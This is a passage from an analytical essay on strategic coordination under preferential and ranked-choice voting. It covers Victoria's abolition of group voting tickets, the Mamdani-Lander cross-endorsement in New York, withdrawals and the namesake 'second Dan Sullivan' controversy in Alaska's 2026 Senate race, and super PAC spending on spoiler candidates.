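New South Wales had already abandoned tickets after its 1999 election, and South Australia and Western Australia abolished them after the Senate did. Victoria was the last state to keep them. Its government introduced a bill to abolish them in July 2026, and the new rules applied at the election of 28 November. Voters above the line must now number at least five groups, and each ballot passes down the candidates of the first group before moving to the second (Premier of Victoria, *Making Victoria's Elections Fairer and More Transparent*,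 2026). Voters below the line must number at least five candidates (The Queenslander, *Upper-house vote change could hand One Nation power*, 2026). In September 2026, Victoria's parliament also voted to end tickets in Melbourne's city council elections, which seems to have been their last use for public office in Australia (The Tally Room, *The final blow to group voting tickets*, 2026).

Parties reacted to the end of tickets before anyone had voted. The Tally Room's *Victorian upper house ballot papers shrink to 16-year low* (2026) counted 303 upper-house candidates, down from 454 in 2022. Under tickets, a small party had a reason to stand in every region, since in any of them it might by luck outlast the other small parties in the count. In 2026, Animal Justice stood in only two of the eight regions.

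Three of the parties that stood were founded by Avi Yemini, whom The Tally Room describes as a far-right campaigner, to harvest upper-house preferences under the old ticket rules. Two of them were called "Free Palestine" and "Climate Action Now". Under those rules, a voter who put a 1 beside either name would have let Yemini's party choose the rest of the ranking. After the law changed, the three parties ran 13 candidates in five lower-house seats, where voters write their own rankings, and The Tally Room could not see what they hoped to gain.

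Purcell, one of four upper-house members who voted against the bill, said nobody wanted tickets but objected to rushing the change through just before an election. The committee had also acknowledged that abolishing tickets while keeping eight regions of five members would make it harder for small parties to win. A party needs 16.7 per cent to be sure of a seat in a region. A single statewide contest would have a much lower quota, but Victoria cannot introduce one without a referendum.

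One Nation's how-to-vote card, which the Victorian Electoral Commission published, shows what a preference deal looks like under the new rules. It listed five boxes for each region and asked supporters to number them "exactly as shown". In the Eastern Victoria region, it ranked the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers second and the Liberals and Nationals fourth. The party could not make anyone follow the card. At the 2022 election, 29.7 per cent of lower-house votes in seven districts fully matched a how-to-vote card, according to the Electoral Matters Committee's *Inquiry into the conduct of the 2022 Victorian state election*.

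### Did coordination depend on secret data?

Irish parties have private data, since they rarely publish their constituency polls. But vote management needs much less precision than a pushover. Suppose North and South's party polls 800 people and persuades exactly enough of North's supporters to close the gap the poll shows. Even if the polling error were twice the sampling error, the party would win both seats about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for the pushover in Case B. A party without a poll could do almost as well using the tallies from the last election, which its rivals also have.

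Secrecy would also be of little use. A letter to several thousand homes soon reaches other parties, and they can do little with the information. In the worked example, West cannot exploit the even split by telling anyone about it, and would need about four more votes in every hundred to overtake South.

The letters work, to the extent that they do, because the request is easy to accept. It comes from the voter's own party, is often signed by the favourite, and helps a candidate the voter would probably have ranked second anyway. Irish parties also contest the same constituencies at every election, so a candidate who gives up votes can expect the party to remember it, and a party that misleads its supporters has to face them again. Still, candidates do not always cooperate, because they are competing with their running mates for the same seats. Some canvass in areas that headquarters has assigned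 to a running mate.

Parties using group voting tickets needed to know even less about voters. Polls could not usefully measure parties with half a per cent of the vote, but Druery's parties did not need such polls, because a broad enough pool of parties could produce a winner even if nobody could predict which one. The parties negotiated in private, but the tickets were public, and election analysts used them to publish calculators that let readers try out different results. Secrecy even hurt Druery in 2022, because the other parties did not find out that Animal Justice planned to break its promise until it was too late to change their own tickets.

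Most voters did not know where their own ballots would go. Those who voted above the line in 2013 could have looked this up, but very few did. A party could exploit this just by lodging a list, without having to predict how its supporters would rank the candidates, find them in a voter file or persuade them of anything.

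## Slates, withdrawals and spoiler candidates in American ranked elections

American parties cannot submit a ranking on their voters' behalf, as Australian parties once did, and American candidates seldom recommend more than a second choice. Parties and candidates can still decide who runs, who drops out and which rival to recommend. The best-documented recent cases come from New York and Alaska, where officials publish the ballots.

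### New York's 2025 mayoral primary

Eleven candidates ran in New York City's Democratic mayoral primary of June 2025, and voters could rank up to five of them. Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, led the independent polls until the last days. Zohran Mamdani, a state legislator, was second and Brad Lander, the city's comptroller, was a distant third.

On 13 June, the day before early voting began, Mamdani and Lander endorsed each other, each asking his supporters to rank him first and the other second. The polls made it clear that Lander would be eliminated before Mamdani. Deshpande and colleagues proved that a pact like this cannot win extra votes for the member who drops out first, so Lander had nothing to gain for himself. But he wanted to stop Cuomo, so it made sense to send his ballots to Mamdani, just as Centre helps Left to beat Right in Case A.

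The pact did not ask anyone to misstate a first choice. A Lander supporter who preferred a third candidate to Mamdani, and ranked Mamdani second out of loyalty to Lander, would have been ranking falsely, but most people who follow such advice probably have no firm view about second place. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, went further by publishing a slate that ranked Mamdani first and Lander second. A Lander supporter who copied it would have made an unnecessary compromise, because a ballot with Lander first and Mamdani second ended up counting for Mamdani anyway.

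A separate campaign told voters not to rank Cuomo at all. Its slogan was DREAM, which at first stood for "Don't Rank Eric or Andrew for Mayor". After the incumbent, Eric Adams, left the primary, the organisers changed it to "Don't Rank Evil Andrew for Mayor". Whether voters who followed this advice cast a false ballot depended on what they thought of the two leading candidates.

| What the voter would have done otherwise | Ballot after following the advice | Does it misstate a preference? | Effect on the final round |
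|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked Mamdani above Cuomo | Mamdani, no Cuomo | No | None |
| Ranked Cuomo but not Mamdani | Neither | It hides one | Cuomo loses a vote |
| Ranked Cuomo above Mamdani | Mamdani, no Cuomo | Yes | Cuomo loses a vote and Mamdani gains one |

Most people who liked the slogan were presumably in the first row, where the advice changed nothing. The slogan could reduce Cuomo's vote only among people who would otherwise have ranked him above Mamdani or ranked him alone. Nobody seems to have measured how many such voters there were.

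Mamdani received about 470,000 first-choice votes, Cuomo 387,000 and Lander 121,000. The other eight candidates received about 93,000 in total. Officials eliminated Lander and these eight together because none of them could still win. Of their 213,000 ballots, about 49 per cent went to Mamdani, 26 per cent to Cuomo and 25 per cent to neither. Mamdani won by 573,000 to 443,000.

Mamdani's pact with Lander didn't decide the election. Cuomo would have needed about 76 per cent of the transferred ballots to overtake Mamdani, and he got 35 per cent. The largest effect that anyone has attributed to an endorsement in an American ranked race is 17 points. An effect of that size would have moved about 20,500 of Lander's ballots. Even if all of those would otherwise have gone to Cuomo, Mamdani would still have won without the pact by about 89,000 votes.

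A pushover strategy would not have worked for Cuomo's supporters either. About 349,000 of them would have had to rank Lander first to eliminate Mamdani, which would have left Cuomo with 38,000 votes.

Candidates elsewhere have since made similar requests. Hutchinson (2026) lists several in *Ranked choice voting elections & collaborative campaigning in 2026*. In Berkeley, California, two candidates for one council seat ran a joint website asking supporters to rank them first and second "in the order you prefer". Supporters could do this and still rank the two in their true order, as long as they ranked all other candidates lower.

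### Withdrawals in Alaska's 2024 House race

Alaska's primary lists all candidates on one ballot, and each voter chooses one. The top four go on to a ranked election in November, and if one withdraws in time, the next finisher can move up.

In August 2024, Mary Peltola, the Democrat who held Alaska's only seat in the US House, won 50.9 per cent of the primary vote. The Republican Nick Begich won 26.6 per cent, and Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican lieutenant governor, won 19.9 per cent. Begich had promised before the primary to withdraw if he finished behind Dahlstrom. Dahlstrom had made no such promise and had Donald Trump's endorsement, but she withdrew three days after the vote. The Republican in fourth place, who had fewer than 700 votes, also withdrew.

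These withdrawals fit Green-Armytage's definition of strategic nomination, since candidates who did not expect to win left the race to help someone they preferred. They did not depend on secret polling, because the primary had given every campaign and every voter the same count of more than 100,000 votes. That count was not a very good forecast, though. Peltola's share fell by more than four points between August and November, when far more people voted.

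Nobody can know what would have happened if Dahlstrom had stayed in the race, but the 2022 transfers suggest why Republicans worried. In August 2022, 21 per cent of Begich's ballots ranked neither finalist. If Dahlstrom had kept 20 per cent of the vote in November 2024, and 21 per cent of her supporters had ranked neither finalist, about 4 per cent of all ballots would have dropped out before the final round. Begich won the actual final round by 2.6 points in the preliminary count. Some of that 4 per cent would not have supported him anyway, so this does not prove that her withdrawal won him the seat, but it shows that a party can have a reason to unite behind one candidate even when ballots are ranked.

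The withdrawals also let two candidates with tiny followings onto the ballot. They were John Wayne Howe of the Alaskan Independence Party and Eric Hafner, a Democrat in a federal prison in New York. The state Democratic Party feared that Hafner would take votes from Peltola and sued unsuccessfully to remove him. Republican-aligned groups reportedly paid to promote Hafner, while Democratic-aligned groups did the same for Howe.

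A spokesperson for the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, has since accused Republicans of recruiting Hafner, according to Newsweek's *Alaska's two Dan Sullivans controversy just got more complicated* (Stanton, 2026). The committee made a weaker claim to another outlet, describing the state Republican Party as supporting Hafner's effort to stay on the ballot rather than persuading him to run, according to ABC News' *Peltola campaign under fire after report that it recruited second Dan Sullivan* (2026).

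In November, Hafner won about 1 per cent of first choices and Howe about 4 per cent. Begich led Peltola both on first choices and in the final round, so neither Hafner nor Howe changed the winner. Hafner received fewer votes than Begich's final margin over Peltola.

In July 2026 the Democrat Matt Schultz ended his House campaign and endorsed the independent Bill Hill. His name stayed on the primary ballot, and he was in third place with 8 per cent when Roll Call's *Senate ballot in Alaska will feature two Dan Sullivans* (2026) appeared, but he was not on the November ballot. In the Senate race, the Democrat David Leslie finished fourth with 1.1 per cent and withdrew. The next finisher, the Republican Gerald Heikes, took his place. This left Peltola as the only Democrat and gave the Republican incumbent another rival for his votes. There is no evidence that Leslie intended this.

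Three Republicans stayed in the governor's race, and two of them, Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor, released a joint video asking Republicans to rank all three. Many Republican voters still didn't rank a second choice.

### How a second Dan Sullivan reached the ballot

In May 2026, Daniel J. Sullivan, a retired teacher from the small town of Petersburg, filed to run as a Republican for Alaska's US Senate seat against the Republican incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan. The teacher acknowledged that the name gave him "an instant megaphone", but said that running was "my choice" (Bohrer, 2026, *The other Dan Sullivan in Alaska’s US Senate race*).

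Alaska's Division of Elections disqualified Dan J. Sullivan after deciding that his candidacy was an attempt to confuse voters. A state judge put him back on the ballot (Ruskin 2026, *Judge puts 2nd Dan Sullivan back on ballot*). On 29 June the state's supreme court unanimously agreed with the judge in a one-page order (Winger 2026, *Alaska Supreme Court Unanimously Keeps Dan J. Sullivan on Primary Ballot*). The justices promised to explain their reasons later but had not done so by late October (Winger 2026, *Federal Government Sues Alaska to Stop Election Returns for U.S. Senate*).

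Peltola, now running for the Senate, won 49.5 per cent in the August primary. The incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan, won 41.4, and Daniel J. Sullivan came third with 2.5, enough for a place on the November ballot. Daniel J. Sullivan changed his voter registration from Republican to undeclared before the general election. The November ballot listed "Dan S. Sullivan (Registered Republican) Incumbent" and "Daniel J. Sullivan Jr.", with no party beside the second name.

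On 28 October, six days before the election, the *New York Times* reported that Democratic operatives had helped to recruit the teacher. According to Stanton's summary of the report, Democratic aides were asked in 2025 to list Alaskans named Dan Sullivan, and the teacher, who disliked Trump, said he was interested in running to help Peltola. People inside the effort called it the "ballot composition project". The *Times* reported that members of Peltola's campaign, her lawyers and senior aides at the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee had contributed to it.

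Everyone accused denied the allegations. Peltola said she had known nothing about any candidate besides herself and the senator, according to ABC News' *Peltola denies knowing about Alaska spoiler candidate as Justice Department escalates investigation* (2026). That article and CBS News' *Peltola says she "knew nothing about" the other Dan Sullivan* (2026) both quoted her as saying she was not interested in tricking voters. Her campaign and the committee said they had no involvement with the second Sullivan, who had said in June that his contact with her campaign amounted to "Zero, none, zilch".

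One of the report's main sources was Elisa Rios, whom Peltola's campaign had fired as manager shortly before the primary. Rios said that Peltola was not directly involved but was "definitely aware", and later tried to retract everything. The Alaskan journalist Dermot Cole assumes that she holds a grudge, but points out that the *Times* also spoke to a dozen people and reviewed dozens of text messages (Cole (2026), in *Another New York Times investigation on Peltola's campaign*). The evidence that Democratic operatives were in contact with the second Sullivan is therefore stronger than the evidence that Peltola knew of it. Cole adds that nothing in the report suggests that Democrats gave him money.

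If the report is right, the operatives had a plan that voters did not know about, but they did not need better polling than anyone else to carry it out. Anyone could have searched Alaska's public list of registered voters for people called Dan Sullivan. The plan would have worked only if some of the senator's supporters marked the wrong name by mistake, and it did not involve asking voters to rank candidates insincerely.

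The senator's side tried to prevent such mistakes. His campaign released a jingle reminding people who preferred another candidate that they could rank the senator second. A former mayor of Anchorage, also named Dan Sullivan, endorsed him and called himself "the OG Dan Sullivan", meaning the original.

### The Justice Department's suit

On 22 October, the US Justice Department sued Alaska, and Trump said he had told it to. The department asked the court to stop the state from certifying the result if the senator lost but would have won with all of his namesake's votes added to his own. It also wanted an investigation into whether people who voted for the second Sullivan had meant to vote for the first. Schneid (2026), in *Trump Thinks Alaskans Could Vote for the Wrong Sullivan*, reported that experts doubted the department had the legal authority.

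Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the suit on 1 November. She found that the National Voter Registration Act, on which the department relied, did not allow it to bring such a claim. As Mollman (2026) reported in *Obama-appointed judge rejects Trump bid to block Alaska Senate results*, she also found that the department had not explained how its remedy could work without threatening the secret ballot. The second reason would apply to any attempt to undo the effects of a namesake. Officials can read every ranking in the cast vote record, but they cannot ask voters what they meant by their rankings.

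The department planned to appeal, then dropped the appeal as moot after Peltola won. Senator Sullivan accepted the certified result on 24 November. The Justice Department's criminal investigation and a state inquiry ordered by the Republican governor, Mike Dunleavy, were still open at that point, and nobody had been charged (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

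### What the Sullivan ballots show

In the count just before certification, Peltola had 144,573 first choices, or 50.10 per cent. That was only about 290 more than half, so the state very nearly needed a ranked count. The senator had 132,054 votes, or 45.76 per cent, and Daniel J. Sullivan had 1.67 per cent.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, used the cast vote record to work out where the two minor candidates' ballots would have gone. The table converts the percentages into approximate vote counts.

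| First choice | Ballots | Peltola ranked above the senator | Senator ranked above Peltola | Neither ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Heikes | 6,229 | 18% (1,120) | 41% (2,550) | 41% (2,550) |
| Daniel J. Sullivan | 4,829 | 34% (1,640) | 23% (1,110) | 43% (2,080) |

With these transfers, Peltola would have won the final round by about 147,300 to 135,700, or 52 to 48 per cent. Peltola also wins under the Justice Department's test. If every vote for the namesake had gone to the senator, he would still have trailed her by about 7,700 votes. Adding all of Heikes's votes would have left him about 1,500 behind.

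The 34 per cent is more surprising. Among people who ranked either main candidate, the second Sullivan took more votes from Peltola than from the senator. Hutchinson found that 73 per cent of those who ranked Peltola higher also put the Democrat first for governor, while 75 per cent of those who ranked the senator higher put a Republican first. Many of those who ranked Peltola higher were therefore probably Democratic-leaning voters making a protest.

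Hutchinson, who writes for FairVote, concludes that Alaskans knew what they were doing. The ballots support this for the 57 per cent of the second Sullivan's voters who also ranked one of the main candidates, but they don't show what the rest intended. About 6 per cent ranked Heikes and neither main candidate, and about 37 per cent, or 1,800 people, ranked none of the other three. Some of those 1,800 may have liked only the second Sullivan. Others may have thought they had voted for the senator, in which case they would have had little reason to look for a second choice.

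If all 1,800 had made that mistake, the senator would have lost about 0.6 per cent of the vote to the second Sullivan. That is far less than the four-point margin, but it would be enough to decide a very close race.

### When a namesake could still change the winner

Under plurality voting, a vote for the wrong Sullivan cannot transfer to the right one. In a 2014 election in India, for example, Chandu Sahu of the Bharatiya Janata Party faced ten independents who shared his name and won by only about 1,200 votes.

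Under IRV, a voter who supports Senator Sullivan but isn't sure which Sullivan on the ballot is the senator can rank both. If the namesake is eliminated first, the ballot then counts as a full vote for the senator, whichever Sullivan the voter ranked higher.

Ranking both Sullivans protects voters who are unsure, but not those who are confident and wrong. It also fails if a voter gives both the same ranking, because officials cannot tell which one the voter wanted. Clear labels on the ballot can help in both situations.

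A namesake could also do more damage when the candidate being copied is close to elimination. In San Francisco's District 7 in 2020, Melgar was 797 votes ahead of Nguyen when Nguyen was eliminated. If a second Melgar had taken 1,900 of her first-choice votes, and 43 per cent of those voters had ranked nobody else, the real Melgar would have lost 817 votes for good. She would have been eliminated instead of Nguyen, and Engardio would have won. The second Melgar would have needed about 5 per cent of the vote, roughly three times what Daniel J. Sullivan won.

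Recruiting a namesake is simpler than organising a pushover because no supporter has to agree to a false ranking, and extra confusion can elect the wrong candidate only if the namesake wins. But it is much harder to hide. In Alaska, news coverage focused on the shared name from the first day, and the label beside the senator's name identified him as the incumbent Sullivan.

### Paying for spoilers in plurality races

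Most American elections still use plurality voting, and in these elections the two parties spend openly on minor candidates who might hurt their opponents. Hutchinson cites an estimate by the news site Axios that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent over $16.5 million in 2026 to promote independent and third-party candidates. The money went to more than 40 House and Senate races, or roughly $400,000 a race. In many of them, the super PACs spent far more than the candidates they promoted did. In Ohio's Senate race, a group aligned with Republicans allegedly sent mailers promoting a socialist.

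The same tactic should be less effective in Alaska. About four in ten of the voters who chose either minor Senate candidate ranked neither Peltola nor the senator. At that rate, a spoiler who takes 1,000 votes from a rival under plurality voting would take about 400 under Alaska's rules, assuming that everyone who ranks a main candidate ranks the rival higher. That number would fall further if more people ranked a second choice.

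Conservative groups tried the tactic in Alaska anyway. Stanton reports that they spent money to boost Richard Grayson, a Green Party candidate who was running for the Senate "for fun". The Democratic committee said Republicans spent nearly half a million dollars to get an Arizona resident, apparently Grayson, onto the ballot. Grayson did not finish high enough in the primary to reach the November ballot under the top-four rule, so he was eliminated before voters ranked any candidates.

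### The vote on repeal

On the day Alaskans chose between the two Sullivans, they also voted on whether to repeal ranked choice voting. The repeal measure had mainly Republican backing (Stone, 2026, *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*). A similar measure in 2024 failed by fewer than 1,000 votes out of more than 320,000. This one trailed by seven points in the unofficial count.

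The dispute over the Sullivans could have pushed voters either way. Those who thought Democrats had abused the ballot might have blamed the open primary, which lets several candidates from one party advance to November. Others might have noticed that they could rank both Sullivans. No survey seems to separate these reactions from ordinary party loyalty.

### What campaign staff say about data

People who run ranked campaigns describe them as much less technical than the theory suggests. For *How to Run a Campaign Under Ranked Choice Voting* (Vanderklipp, 2026), the Sightline Institute, a research group in the Pacific Northwest, interviewed seven campaign staff and organisers from Alaska and Portland. They said the core of the work was still contacting voters, keeping messages clear and winning endorsements.

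Marchel Kaleikini, who canvassed for a Portland council candidate in 2024, said that the campaign's app for recording conversations with voters could not handle rankings, so the team had to request special questions. A campaign that cannot easily record its supporters' second choices has no good way to predict transfers, let alone find the few thousand voters a pushover strategy would need. Seven interviews cannot show what better-funded campaigns do, and staff who had planned something underhand would have had little reason to mention it.

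Campaigns receive similar advice. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting Candidate Strategy Guide* advises candidates to seek as many first choices as possible and to ask rivals' supporters, including people with an opponent's sign outside their house, for second or third place. It gives no advice on asking supporters to rank a rival first.

It recommends cross-endorsements, citing Angelita Morillo and Tiffany Koyama Lane, who campaigned together in one of Portland's three-member districts in 2024. Each was by far the most popular second choice among the other's supporters, and both won seats. Evelyn Kocher, who ran Morillo's campaign, told Sightline that volunteers could carry both candidates' leaflets.

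Campaigns have even less evidence about how votes will transfer in places that are new to ranked ballots. These places have no cast vote records from earlier local ranked elections, so campaigns have to estimate transfers from polls alone. Washington, D.C., held its first ranked primary in June 2026, after voters approved the change in 2024. Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, first used ranked ballots for its own offices that November, and Seattle will follow in 2027.
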